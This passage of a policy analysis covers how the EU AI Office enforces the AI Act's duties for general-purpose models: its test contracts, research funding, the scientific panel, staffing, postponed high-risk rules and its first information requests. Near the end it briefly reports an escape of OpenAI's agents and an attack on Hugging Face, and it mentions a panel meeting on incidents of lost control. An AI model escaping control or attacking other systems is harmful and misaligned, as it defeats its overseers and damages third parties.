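The AI Office needs its own tests to run such an evaluation. In 2025 it offered six contracts worth €9.08m in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four contracts each cover one of the Code's four kinds of risk, a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth pays for software and computing to test AI agents. About €1.8m of the total was for loss of control.

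Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on each risk to agree on how harm might happen and on thresholds for concern. They then build tests and, on request, carry out more complex studies. In an uplift study, for example, one group attempts part of a dangerous task with an AI model while another uses only ordinary tools, and the researchers compare how far each gets. The contractors also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents.

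Only the Commission has access to the new tests. This stops companies from training their models on the questions, but it also stops other scientists from checking the tests and other governments from using them. The Commission could preserve more of the public benefit by publishing the methods and keeping only the questions secret.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the team working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors for a three-year programme. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, leads the sociotechnical risks team, which includes the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That team's work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The teams had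 therefore been working for about seven months, with more than two years left, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

### Safety money and money to build AI

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, pays for longer-term work. In 2024 it offered €15m for research on making AI more robust and easier to explain, and €50m in the same round for making large AI models more capable.

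| Programme | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office contracts | €9.08m | Testing models for systemic risks |
| Pilot for AI testing facilities | €1.5m | Preparing future EU laboratories |
| Horizon Europe, 2024 | €15m | Robust and explainable AI |
| Horizon Europe, 2024 | €50m | More capable AI models |
| AI gigafactories, announced in 2025 | €20bn | Computing centres for building advanced AI |

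The figure for the pilot comes from the European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. The €20bn includes both public and private money, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures, but it is about 2,200 times the value of the AI Office's contracts. Delaney and colleagues found that companies already have commercial reasons to work on robustness, so not all of the €15m for robust and explainable AI went to neglected risks.

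In June 2026 the Commission also chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). If the project succeeds, the Commission will have to regulate a model it sponsored.

### Sixty scientists and a small office

The Act also gives outside scientists a formal way to warn of risks. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts, most of them academics, to a scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on testing methods and on which models pose systemic risks.

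If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for the stricter rules, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". At least a simple majority of the panel must agree. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. It can question the company and test the model, or hire independent experts, including panel members, to test it. An alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this, but the Commission would find it hard to ignore a majority of the EU's chosen experts.

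On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. It also discussed self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The meeting brought recent findings quickly to a regulator that has the power to act on them.

Some panel members have other roles. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the Code. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which sells tests to the AI Office, while the panel advises that office on how to test. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which is more than California did for its report. But members should also stay out of decisions about their own organisations' work.

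The AI Office was slow to hire. Its post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. By then the duties had applied for four months. The office found a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, only around the time enforcement began (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

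*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement started. The Commission's own figure for the safety unit is more than 40, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By either count, the unit is much smaller than AISI, which has no legal powers. In July, EU Careers (2026) was still advertising for people to develop tests and benchmarks.

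### Late standards and postponed rules

Critics say that writing a law before the science is ready leads to vague duties and missed deadlines. The duty to test for loss of control is certainly vague. If the AI Office fined a company for a poor test, the company could argue that nobody had a better one, and for some dangers that might be true.

The missed deadlines mostly concern another part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Europe's standards bodies were due to give companies detailed technical standards for these systems by April 2025, but the standards were late. In July 2026, a few weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU adopted an amendment to postpone them, known as the digital omnibus on AI.

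The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. It cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

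The second reason weakens the critics' case. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement (Gao, 2026, *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*). Choosing an office requires no scientific breakthrough, and neither do many of the late standards, which deal with matters such as record-keeping and human supervision. Slow committees and unrealistic dates explain much of this delay.

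The duties on loss of control, where the science really was immature, arrived on time because the Code called for the best methods available without waiting for a standard. By accepting a vague rule, the EU avoided a delay like that of the high-risk rules, which depended on precise standards and slipped by 16 months. A vague rule can become more precise as tests improve, but until then companies do not know exactly what they must do, and the AI Office may hesitate to fine them.

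The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards or other guidance were available. This would have set a bad precedent for AI safety, because companies help write European standards, and those that disliked the rules would have gained from every month of disagreement. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead. The Act also lets the Commission write mandatory specifications if the standards bodies fail, but MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission was not considering this.

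### How a duty creates demand for research

Defenders of the Act can reply that some of the research would not exist without it, the clearest example being the AI Office's contracts. The tender notice justifies them by citing the articles that let the office monitor companies, test models and restrict their sale. Without the power to restrict models, officials would have less need for a threshold for doing so.

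The deadline attracted private donors too. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project to test models for manipulation. The project was meant to give the AI Office usable measures before its powers took effect. Another grant supports FAR.AI's tests for the office's team working on manipulation. The grants suggest that €9m was too little, since donors were helping to pay for work the EU needed to enforce its own law.

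Companies may also fund research, because a fine for failing to assess a danger gives them a reason to study even harm to strangers, which firms in Tsoy's model mostly neglect. However, a company that fears a fine wants a test that satisfies the AI Office, and the cheapest such test may reveal little about the danger. The value of the research that the law requires therefore depends on how well the regulator can recognise a bad test, which is a strong argument for spending public money on the regulator's own scientists.

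The other advantage is access to data, because the AI Office can demand records that a grant could not buy. It can also require access to a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying. AISI had to rely on goodwill when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to hold back new models. However, the AI Office's powers do not cover models that companies keep off the EU market.

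Access is also limited to the regulator and its contractors. The Act requires officials to keep what they learn under Article 55 confidential, including trade secrets, so most university researchers have no more information than before. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A similar right for AI models would come close to what Strauss and colleagues proposed, and would turn some of the regulator's private evidence into a public good.

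### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

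This is evidence that companies are disclosing more to the regulator, or at least that they can no longer refuse without risking a fine. Their answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies did new research or only described what they were already doing.

Public disclosure has changed more clearly in areas that have little to do with long-term risk. Companies must publish summaries of their models' training material. They must also label AI-generated images, videos and audio, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do so, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). OpenAI, which signed the code, has extended its hidden markings to audio. Methods for marking content already existed, so companies could follow a precise rule quickly.

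The escape of OpenAI's agents was a harder test, and it came about two weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at another company might not qualify. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, but AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could issue guidance on how far that exemption reaches, and a court may eventually have to decide.

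It will take longer to learn whether the Act has changed what companies study. Someone could repeat the count by Delaney and colleagues to see whether papers on loss of control or multi-agent safety became more common after August 2025. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the EU alone, because California's law took effect five months after the European duties began and covers many of the same companies.
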